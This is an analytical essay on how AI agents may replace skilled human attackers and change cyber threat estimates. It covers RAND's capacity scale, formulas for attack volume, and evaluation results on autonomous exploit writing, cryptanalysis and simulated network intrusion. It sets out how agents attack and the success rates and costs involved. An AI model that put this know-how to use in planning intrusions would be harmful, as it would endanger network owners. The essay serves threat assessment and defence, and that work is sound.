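# AI agents as a substitute for skilled attackers, and how threat estimates change

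## How skilled labour has limited attacks

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, choosing each step itself. Given access to a computer network and a goal, it can run a command, read the output and decide what to try next. People who break into networks work in much the same way. For most of the history of computing, simple programs could spread on their own or try a million passwords, but any task that required judgement needed a person, usually one with years of practice.

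A threat estimate is a judgement about who might attack a given target, by what means, how often and with what result. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide how much defence to buy. Because competent attackers are few, analysts can assume that most targets are safe from them most of the time. That assumption may no longer hold if competent attackers stop being scarce.

Research on AI misuse has usually addressed the narrower question of uplift, which is how much more a human attacker achieves with AI than the same person would without it. For example, a criminal might write better code with a chatbot's help. Substitution means AI doing attack work that would otherwise need another skilled person. If a gang uses AI instead of recruiting three programmers, those programmers' time no longer limits how many victims the gang can take on.

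In mid-2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, as Bruce Schneier reported in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). One long-standing assumption of this kind is that skilled attackers are scarce.

### The work in an intrusion

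Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain (or "kill chain"), the sequence of steps from finding a target to stealing data or causing damage. The intruder first picks an organisation and learns what software it exposes to the internet. The intruder then needs a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceived employee or an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. The first machine often holds little of value, so the intruder moves on to others, collecting access rights and avoiding notice, before copying data out or locking it up for ransom. An operation is one attempted attack on one target, and a campaign is a set of operations by the same attacker.

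Before capable AI, attackers needed people to carry out most of an attack reliably. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, find that attackers could reliably automate few of the steps, partly because companies' internal networks differ so much.

Writing exploits took especially patient labour. Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting software flaws for a living. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a March 2026 essay he published with Erin Ptacek, he recalls that top exploit developers once had to master the mechanics of font rendering. Font code handles a lot of data that an attacker can supply, and its layout in memory gave developers the control they needed to make an exploit reliable. He estimates that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and the rest on work that resembles slow jigsaw puzzles. Ablon and Bogart, whose 2017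 research Murphy and Stone cite, found that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. They also found that vulnerability researchers lose their relevance after about three years, so the field constantly needs new experts.

A skilled operator is someone who can carry out the expert parts of an attack. The human bottleneck is the limit on how many attacks can happen, given how many skilled operators there are and how much time they have. Murphy and Stone argue that this limit has held attacks down, and that vulnerable companies were never in short supply. Well-paid software jobs draw away many people with the right skills, at least in countries with a technology industry. The risk of arrest deters others.

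The argument that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited attacks rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has counted criminal hackers. The main evidence is that many companies neglect basic precautions and have not suffered for it. In addition, the ransomware gang Conti listed open jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. Conti plausibly had more potential victims than its staff could attack, though it might just have been replacing people who left.

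### Attacker scarcity

Defenders have come to rely on the shortage of skilled attackers. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the defender's assumption that expert attackers are too few to pursue most targets. In its example, a software company with 50 employees may have poor defences but faces minimal risk of a targeted, expert intrusion, because anyone able to carry one out has more valuable targets. Large firms benefit from the shortage in a different way. So few groups can sustain an operation against a hardened network that a big security team can plan for a limited number of serious attempts and trust periodic reviews to catch the few that get through.

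Ptacek finds that the assumption covers equipment as well as companies. Every regional bank and hospital chain in North America has routers and printers, and fixing a flaw in one can mean driving out to push a button on it. A criminal who exploits such a device might collect a ransom, but a reliable way into the Chrome browser is worth far more. The best people therefore work on Chrome, and plenty of duller software has never had an expert look at it. Ptacek says every IT department in North America factors this into its risk analysis.

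Official figures suggest that many businesses neglect basic security, though surely not all do. Murphy and Stone quote a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. They take this as the behaviour of managers who expect no attack, or expect an attack to do little damage, and they concede that this neglect has on the whole made sense so far. Inertia and small budgets would produce similar figures, so the survey cannot show how much of the neglect comes from a belief that attackers are scarce. The cause hardly matters for the threat estimate, because the systems are neglected either way and their owners have relied on few capable people looking for weaknesses in them.

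A shortage of skilled attackers never protected against crude attacks. Schneier recounts that in 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He regards that as partly bravado, but such a claim still depended on skill. So-called script kiddies had little skill and ran tools that other people had written. Well before AI, the spread of these tools increased the number of potential attackers by letting people attack without much skill.

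A ready-made tool, however, does much the same thing to every target, and it fails where a target differs from what its author expected. Attackers therefore had to choose between reaching many targets and attacking each one well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) illustrates this choice with phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money. Generic messages sent in bulk are profitable despite a tiny success rate. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one person's contacts and writes a message that person will believe. This works much better but takes skilled labour for every victim, so most people have received many generic messages and very few tailored ones.

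### Headcount in RAND's scale

The assumption is easiest to see where somebody has put numbers on it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* to work out how AI companies could protect their models from theft. It needed a way to rank the thieves. After consulting experts it defined five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which rank cyber operations by the people and money behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the scale and reproduce the definitions, which come down to this:

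| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who typically operates here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders |
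| OC4 | 100, from a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Each row is a rough ceiling, so an operation belongs to a level if it is about as capable as the team described, or less capable. Each step up from OC2 multiplies the team size by ten. Operations also take longer at higher levels, so total labour grows faster than headcount, from several weeks of one person's work at OC2 to 100 person-years at OC4. Money and infrastructure increase too, and attackers at the top two levels also have state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

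RAND acknowledges that its scale is a simplification, since it combines attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target into a single ranking. This works tolerably well while those factors rise and fall together, as they do when an attacker can get the work of 100 specialists only by finding, paying and managing 100 specialists. An attacker who has agents that can do such work but no state backing does not clearly fit any row in the table.

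The scale also indicates how often serious attacks can happen. By its definitions, the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations those states prioritise most. At the upper limit of 100 people each, 100 OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 specialists for a year. States do have workforces on that scale. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Neither figure includes the number of people each operation needs, but both concern organisations that have to choose their targets.

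RAND then had experts score how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be at each level. A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation could carry out the method in practice, usually against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND cautions that many attempts at the same level raise the chance that at least one succeeds. This matters far more for a company that might face the equivalent of an expert team every week than for one that expects to face such a team at most once a decade.

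### From the 2018 forecast to token throughput

In 2017, before machines could supply this skilled labour, Allen and Chan wrote in a Belfer Center report on AI and national security that work requiring a lot of it might in future be largely automated and easy to buy on the black market. One example was the long, stealthy intrusions typical of state hackers.

Brundage and colleagues developed this idea into an argument the following year, starting from two properties that AI systems commonly have. An efficient system, once trained, completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could. A scalable system can complete many more instances of the task if it is copied or given more computing power. When efficient systems spread, more people can carry out a given attack. If the systems are also scalable, attackers who already had the means can strike far more often. Once attacks are cheap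 and frequent, targets that were previously not worth the effort can become worthwhile. In spear phishing, they suggested, an attacker might no longer even need to speak the victim's language.

The 2018 report made this case without an example of an AI system that could run an intrusion. Its examples of progress were image recognition, synthetic faces and game playing, and it warned against expecting rapid progress on any particular task. It also said the threats would expand if adequate defences did not develop. The report is therefore best read as a deduction about what would follow if AI could do the work, and it gives little indication of when that would happen. Its three effects are still a useful checklist, because a threat estimate has to cover who can attack, how often, and whom.

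In October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents were now hacking computers, and that AI could make rare expertise a commodity by reducing the skill, cost and time an attack requires. They expected the most skilled humans to outperform agents for now, but thought a less skilled agent could still help an attacker by working faster or on more targets at once.

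In January 2026, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* recommended that people start assuming that token throughput, rather than the number of hackers a state or criminal group employs, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits, break into networks and stay there. Tokens are the small units of text that language models read and write, and token throughput is the number of tokens an attacker can buy or compute per unit of time. It is a measure of how much agent labour is available. Heelan made the recommendation after watching agents write dozens of working exploits for a previously unknown flaw.

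Heelan is more confident that agents can automate exploit development than work inside a victim's live network. Getting results by spending more tokens requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate, automatic check on whether it has found one. In exploit development, the agent can test each attempt on the attacker's own computer by checking whether the program does something forbidden, and a failed attempt wastes only tokens. The attacker cannot do all the searching in advance for work inside a live network, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says his experiments provide less information about that work. He would still plan for its automation because he thinks preparing unnecessarily would do less harm than being caught unprepared.

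## The difference between helping attackers and replacing them

Heelan recommends basing threat estimates on token throughput instead of headcount. To do that, analysts need evidence about what agents do without people, but most studies of AI misuse have measured uplift, or how much AI helps people.

### How an uplift study works

An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Researchers give volunteers the same task and randomly choose who may use AI, while the rest use ordinary tools such as a search engine. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference in their results larger than chance would normally produce is probably due to the AI.

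Researchers use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has used it for any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ties it to harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that doesn't involve a human.

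*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio U, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. A U of 1 means AI made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. Of the nine public evaluations in the paper's table, eight dealt with biological, chemical or similar weapons, and only one with computers. In that one, Meta had 62 of its own volunteers try a hacking challenge and found no significant gain from AI.

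In May 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published a much larger cybersecurity study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They ran a randomised trial for UK AISI with 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half had access to leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, which covered work on networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

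AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who finished a challenge, novices worked 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences, like most of the others, were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI giving people the basics and perhaps the motivation to continue. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model decline at least one request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

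A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence of safety. Dividing 157 people by skill and again by access to AI leaves groups so small that a study could miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers studying dangerous abilities should worry more about missing an effect than about raising a false alarm, and should recruit enough people to make a miss unlikely.

Uplift studies have other weaknesses. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Researchers cannot recruit real criminals, so they use students and professionals, who lack a criminal's motives. A study can test only a few routes to the goal, so finding no uplift on those is weak evidence about the others. Participants in the group without AI can easily cheat by opening a chatbot in another browser tab. The model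 may also change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. By the time they publish, people have become better at using AI and newer models are out, and repeating the study means recruiting participants again.

### Work with no participant present

Uplift studies measure only participants' results, a more basic limit that better recruitment would not fix. If an agent could work through fifty other targets while the participant slept, neither group's score would change.

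The RAND team soon tried the same challenges without the human participants, who had had eight hours and a chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

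Not all of that improvement can be credited to removing the person, because the models were also newer and, in one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress. The challenges also did not include a defender trying to stop the intruder.

A university hacking contest allows a closer comparison because people and agents had access to the same models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event, in which players break into prepared systems to recover hidden strings of text. The 17 challenges were new, so no model could have seen published solutions. Players could consult an AI assistant built on three Claude models. The researchers also ran four agents on the same models, with up to three attempts per challenge.

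The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95. Many players, meanwhile, had ended up slowly relaying commands and output between the assistant and the computer. They typically pasted back the output of a suggested command 23 seconds after receiving it, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. Poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than limits in the model's reasoning did.

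This was the best result from 12 combinations of agent and model, and the same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model. Still, the contest suggests that a person using AI can do worse than the AI would alone, for example by describing the problem badly. When that happens, an uplift study that tests only people using AI will underestimate the agent.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a group in which the AI works alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes one. Such a group shows whether the participant contributes anything, but it still measures how well one attempt goes, not how many attempts an attacker has the resources to make.

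### Two ways to count operations

The difference is easier to see in two small formulas. With uplift, the number of operations a group can run in a year is

**operations = H × r × (1 + u)**

where H is the number of people, r is the number of operations each could run without AI, and u is the uplift, so that 0.5 means 50% more. If performance means operations per year, then 1 + u is the ratio U. With substitution, the number is

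**operations = min(H × s, B / c)**

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. The span of supervision, s, is the number of operations one person can oversee in a given period, here a year. B is the budget for agents and c is the cost of one operation. H × s is therefore the most that the people can oversee, and B / c is the most that the money can buy.

A hypothetical gang of 10 people who can each run 4 operations a year can run 40 in total. If AI helps each person run 50% more, the total rises to 60. If agents run the operations instead and each person can oversee 100 a year, the gang could supervise 1,000. But at $500 per operation, a budget of $100,000 pays for only 200, so the gang is now limited by its budget rather than by its number of people.

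Recruiting an eleventh member would add 4 operations a year without AI, 6 with the uplift, and none with agents. With agents, eight of the original ten members could leave and the other two could still oversee all 200 operations, while doubling the budget would double the number of attacks. Murphy and Stone's argument that trained people limit attacks today amounts to saying that H × r determines the number of attacks. Once agents can replace skilled people, an analyst can't estimate the number of attacks from the size of the gang alone.

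Both formulas count attempts, and agents might succeed less often than experts. Agents can still produce more successes if they make enough attempts. If the 40 manual operations succeed 20% of the time, they produce 8 successes, while 200 agent operations at 5% produce 10. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this argument about an attacker who wants profit from many victims and does not care which ones, in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. A low success rate can be profitable if each attempt is cheap. An uplift study would record an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts as bad at the task.

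The uplift figure for the first formula is hard to get from a trial. An 18-point rise in the share of novices who finish a challenge is not an 18% rise in operations per year, and finishing faster leads to more operations only if people use the saved time on another target.

Robotics researchers have measured something close to s for years. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) uses "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood) relates it to how long a robot stays active and how much of that time needs a person's attention. A robot that stays active for 30 minutes on 5 minutes of attention gives a fan-out of about 6. The invented gang's span works the same way, since a person who oversees 100 operations in a 2,000-hour working year has 20 hours for each.

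Such calculations tend to be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models overestimate how many robots people manage in practice. The time a robot can safely run alone sets the upper bound on that number, but people act on their own guess of that time. An attacker who does not trust the agents will check on them more often than necessary, which lowers s.

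On the money side, the closest equivalent is *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation that converts computing power into "digital workers", meaning the number of people needed to do the same amount of a task. B / c similarly converts an attacker's budget into a number of operations rather than workers.

### When agents do most of the work

An agent can change threat estimates without carrying out the whole attack. Irregular argues that speeding up the steps where expertise is scarce is enough, even if a person still directs the operation. The effect of partial automation depends on how much human time the attack still requires.

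If agents take over a share f of the human work in each operation, a person still has to do the remaining 1 − f, and can handle at most **1 / (1 − f)** times as many operations as before. This is the limit in Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. The table applies this limit to the invented gang, whose members each spend 500 hours on a manual operation.

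| Share of human work done by agents | Human hours left per operation | Operations per person per year | Increase | People needed for 200 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 4 | none | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 5 times | 10 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 10 times | 5 |
| 96% | 20 | 100 | 25 times | 2 |
| 99% | 5 | 400 | 100 times | 1, working half the time |

Automating the last human steps increases a person's capacity the most. Automating the first 80% of the work multiplies capacity by 5, and automating the next 19% multiplies it by another 20. Anthropic reported that AI did 80 to 90% of the work for GTG-1002, a state-backed group that misused Claude in 2025. If that figure were a share of working time, it would mean 5 to 10 times as many operations per person.

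Once 80% of the work is automated, though, ten people can run all 200 operations that this gang's $100,000 will buy. Automating more of the work adds no attacks until the budget grows or the price falls, but it lets five people, then two, then one do what used to take fifty, so many more groups could attack on that scale.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and the easiest to get wrong is that f is the share of time agents take over, not the share of tasks. Suppose an operation has ten tasks and agents do nine of them, but the tenth takes half the hours. Then f is 50%, so the person can handle twice as many operations. Using the share of tasks, 90%, would wrongly give ten times as many.

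The formula also leaves out any new work that agents create for people. At 99%, the person has 5 hours left per operation, and if checking the agents' output takes another 5, the increase drops from 100 times to 50. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this kind of overhead. In the model, people have to specify what they want, check the results and correct mistakes, and this work grows in proportion to the total amount of work. Better agents reduce the human hours per task, but twice the work still takes twice the human hours until the human share reaches zero, when the amount of work suddenly stops affecting human hours. Liang calls this sudden change the prediction most likely to be wrong, since agents that learn during a task might need less and less guidance. Automatic checks would also reduce the time people spend checking, which fits Heelan's view that exploit development will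 be easier to automate than work inside a live network.

The position of the human steps in an attack matters as well as their length. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that firms gain more from AI when the steps it can do are next to each other, because AI can then carry them out as a chain. A firm can even gain by giving AI a step that humans do better, if this keeps a chain unbroken. An attacker whose agents need a minute of help every hour has to stay at the keyboard, while one whose agents need only a long decision at the start can then let them run unattended, although the total human time may be the same.

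Finally, the formula treats everyone's hours as interchangeable. If the gang has one exploit writer and nine other members, the nine may be waiting on that person, and automating exploit writing could help far out of proportion to its share of the hours. If the steps left after automation are ones only the exploit writer can do, the other nine can't help with them.

The formula also covers the number of operations, which is separate from the speed of each one. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents sharing a single job fell well short of the speed-up that Amdahl's law allows, even when the job divided neatly. Agents attacking separate companies need to coordinate less, so an attacker can add operations without making any of them faster.

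### Whether substitution is just a large uplift

Someone still orders the attack, so one could object that substitution is only a very large uplift to that person. The invented gang went from 40 operations to 200, so U is 5 and a second concept seems unnecessary.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. It calls a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift", a better chance of success "efficacy uplift", and reaching richer or better-defended victims "target uplift". This scheme covers all the effects of replacing skilled attackers with AI agents because it keeps the factors separate. A single ratio can't show which of them changed.

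A single ratio, U, is informative as long as the number of people limits how many operations a group can run. If each member of a gang can run 4 operations without agents and oversee 100 with them, U is 25 whether the gang has one member or a thousand, provided it can pay for the agents. An analyst could therefore measure U in one group and apply it to another.

That stops working when money is the limit. If the budget stays at $100,000, each operation still costs $500, and agents run every operation, a gang of any size can run 200. A gang of 2 could have run 8 by hand, so its U is 25. U is 5 for a gang of 10, and only 1.25 for a gang of 40, which could have run 160 by hand. The agents are identical in all three cases, and defenders face the same number of attacks. U now mostly reflects how much money the gang has per member, and doubling the budget would double U with no change in the AI.

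The ratio can also miss attacks that run in parallel. An expert who always solves a certain challenge will solve it with AI too, so a study that scores success will put U at 1. But with AI, the same expert might be able to run 20 agents against 20 targets at once. Anthropic found in a hacking contest that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes, partly because several copies were working on different challenges at the same time. It said that adding agents is arguably easier than finding more human experts. Researchers could count how many targets a participant gets through in a week, but the count would depend on how many agents they paid for.

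Skill is even harder to express as a ratio. A person who could do nothing unaided has a performance of zero, and dividing by zero makes U infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a useful warning that AI has turned someone harmless into a threat. But U is infinite whether that person carries out one new attack a year or 200, and whether they had to learn anything or only had to pay.

Increasingly, an attacker may need only enough money to run a model. UK AISI found that letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical sophistication. Anthropic studied people who used AI for cyber operations and found that attackers no longer need to be among the most technically sophisticated to work across the whole attack chain.

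Skilled people still get more out of agents. The developers of the best agent in Tang and colleagues' contest later returned to the five challenges it had failed. With a few human hints, it solved two of them, and its new score of 5,700 would have won the contest. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, Mitchell (2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on the Hack The Box training platform, and finds large productivity gains for experienced teams that used agents and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 120 teams using agents and 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid. Because teams had registered as one kind or the other, the two groups may have differed in ability from the start.

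The experts who advised Murray and colleagues were also least sure about the volume of attacks. Nine of them estimated AI's effect in one attack scenario, and they disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. Trials that score one participant on one task will do little to reduce that disagreement.

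## What agents can do alone in tests

Tests without human help can narrow the disagreement about attack volume, because they show which parts of an attack an agent can finish alone. Heelan's two conditions for handing a task to an agent are that it can search for a solution without help and that the result can be checked automatically. It also matters whether the agent can do the search offline. Breaking into a network, moving between its machines, keeping access and copying data out all require some searching in the victim's live systems.

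Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much difference a live network makes. Suppose each attempt at a step works with probability q, independently of the others. Offline, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, an agent that makes 50 attempts succeeds 92% of the time, and a bigger budget brings it closer to certainty. In a live network, suppose each failed attempt also has probability d of getting the agent caught and thrown out. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of success is then

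**q / (q + d(1 − q))**

which is only 51% when q and d are both 5%. More attempts can't raise that figure. The attacker needs an agent that fails less often or less visibly, or has to start again on another victim.

Attackers rarely publish their results, so Heelan suggests watching a comparable legal job, site reliability engineering, which keeps companies' live systems running. Like attackers, these engineers can make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the main database. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies start selling general-purpose models that do it, he thinks the same models are more likely to manage work inside a victim's network.

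### Exploits and cryptography

Heelan's own experiment covered exploit development, which meets both conditions and happens offline. His target was QuickJS, a real but small program that runs JavaScript code. One of his agents had found an unpublished flaw in it, so the models had no existing exploit to copy. He gave agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 six scenarios with different protections switched on and different goals for the exploit. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

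Most solutions took less than an hour. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. That was enough for all but the hardest scenario, which GPT-5.2 solved in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, for about $50. That figure covers only the successful run, and Heelan, who had four agents working in parallel, puts the true cost closer to $150. As the scenarios got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and he reached his budget limit before finding the limit of what the models could do.

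He cautions that the agents' success against QuickJS doesn't prove they could succeed against a browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. He also notes that the agents built new exploits by combining known gaps in the protections, and didn't find a new, general way to defeat any protection. The second caveat does little to reassure defenders, since human exploit developers usually rely on the same gaps.

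Heelan asked AI companies to test their models on real, hard targets with unknown flaws, and some evaluators now do this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the database server. The flaw affected several release lines, including the newest at the time. The database is a more useful target for an attacker than QuickJS, which weakens the first caveat.

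In cryptography, a model replaced much scarcer expertise, at a much higher price. A digital signature proves who sent a message or published a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the report, according to PostQuantum.com.

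The model did not work entirely alone, because a researcher took part, and finding a mathematical weakness is far from carrying out an operation against a target. Still, the inputs fit RAND's scale poorly. One person working for 60 hours is well within OC2, the level of an individual professional hacker, but the work cost ten times the OC2 budget. It produced a specialist result that years of review by human experts had not. Like exploit development, this work is done offline, so it alerts nobody.

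### How long a task agents can finish

UK AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses. The institute timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

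In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin in the spring of 2026.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did too well on the tasks for the test to measure how much further they could go. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once UK AISI lifted its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI could not say whether the two models had started a faster trend, so there is no reliable doubling time for the strongest models of late 2026.

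The earlier trend looks fairly solid. Dropping any one model leaves the 4.7-month doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but for a 50% chance of success, so that figure can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

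### Simulated networks

A model could do well on separate tasks and still fail partway through a whole attack. Zhuo and colleagues noted in February 2026 that common benchmarks left out critical steps, such as combining several exploits. UK AISI tests longer sequences on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must work through step by step.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with network access, and the designers planted a route for it to find. A second range, Cooling Tower, stayed unsolved for longer.

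The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Agents were given only a goal, which was to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome, shown here with the earlier results.

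| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Its failure on Zero Energy suggests that the new range is harder, although UK AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row on this network rule out, at 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78%. A model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time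 in twenty.

A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The figures in most headlines come from the single best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

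When known methods were not enough, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behavior on its ranges before. An agent that can investigate an unfamiliar system is less limited than a ready-made attack tool, and such investigation is a large part of what skilled operators do.

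A configuration mistake in the test let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that they effectively started as an intruder who already has a foothold. UK AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the agents had less to navigate but also fewer ways in and no employees to deceive.

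Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen that covers breaking in. Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it had a stolen employee login. It was also the only model tested that broke in from outside and took control without a login. In the next version of Zero Energy, UK AISI plans to separate breaking in from moving through the network by starting some runs outside it and others from a foothold inside.

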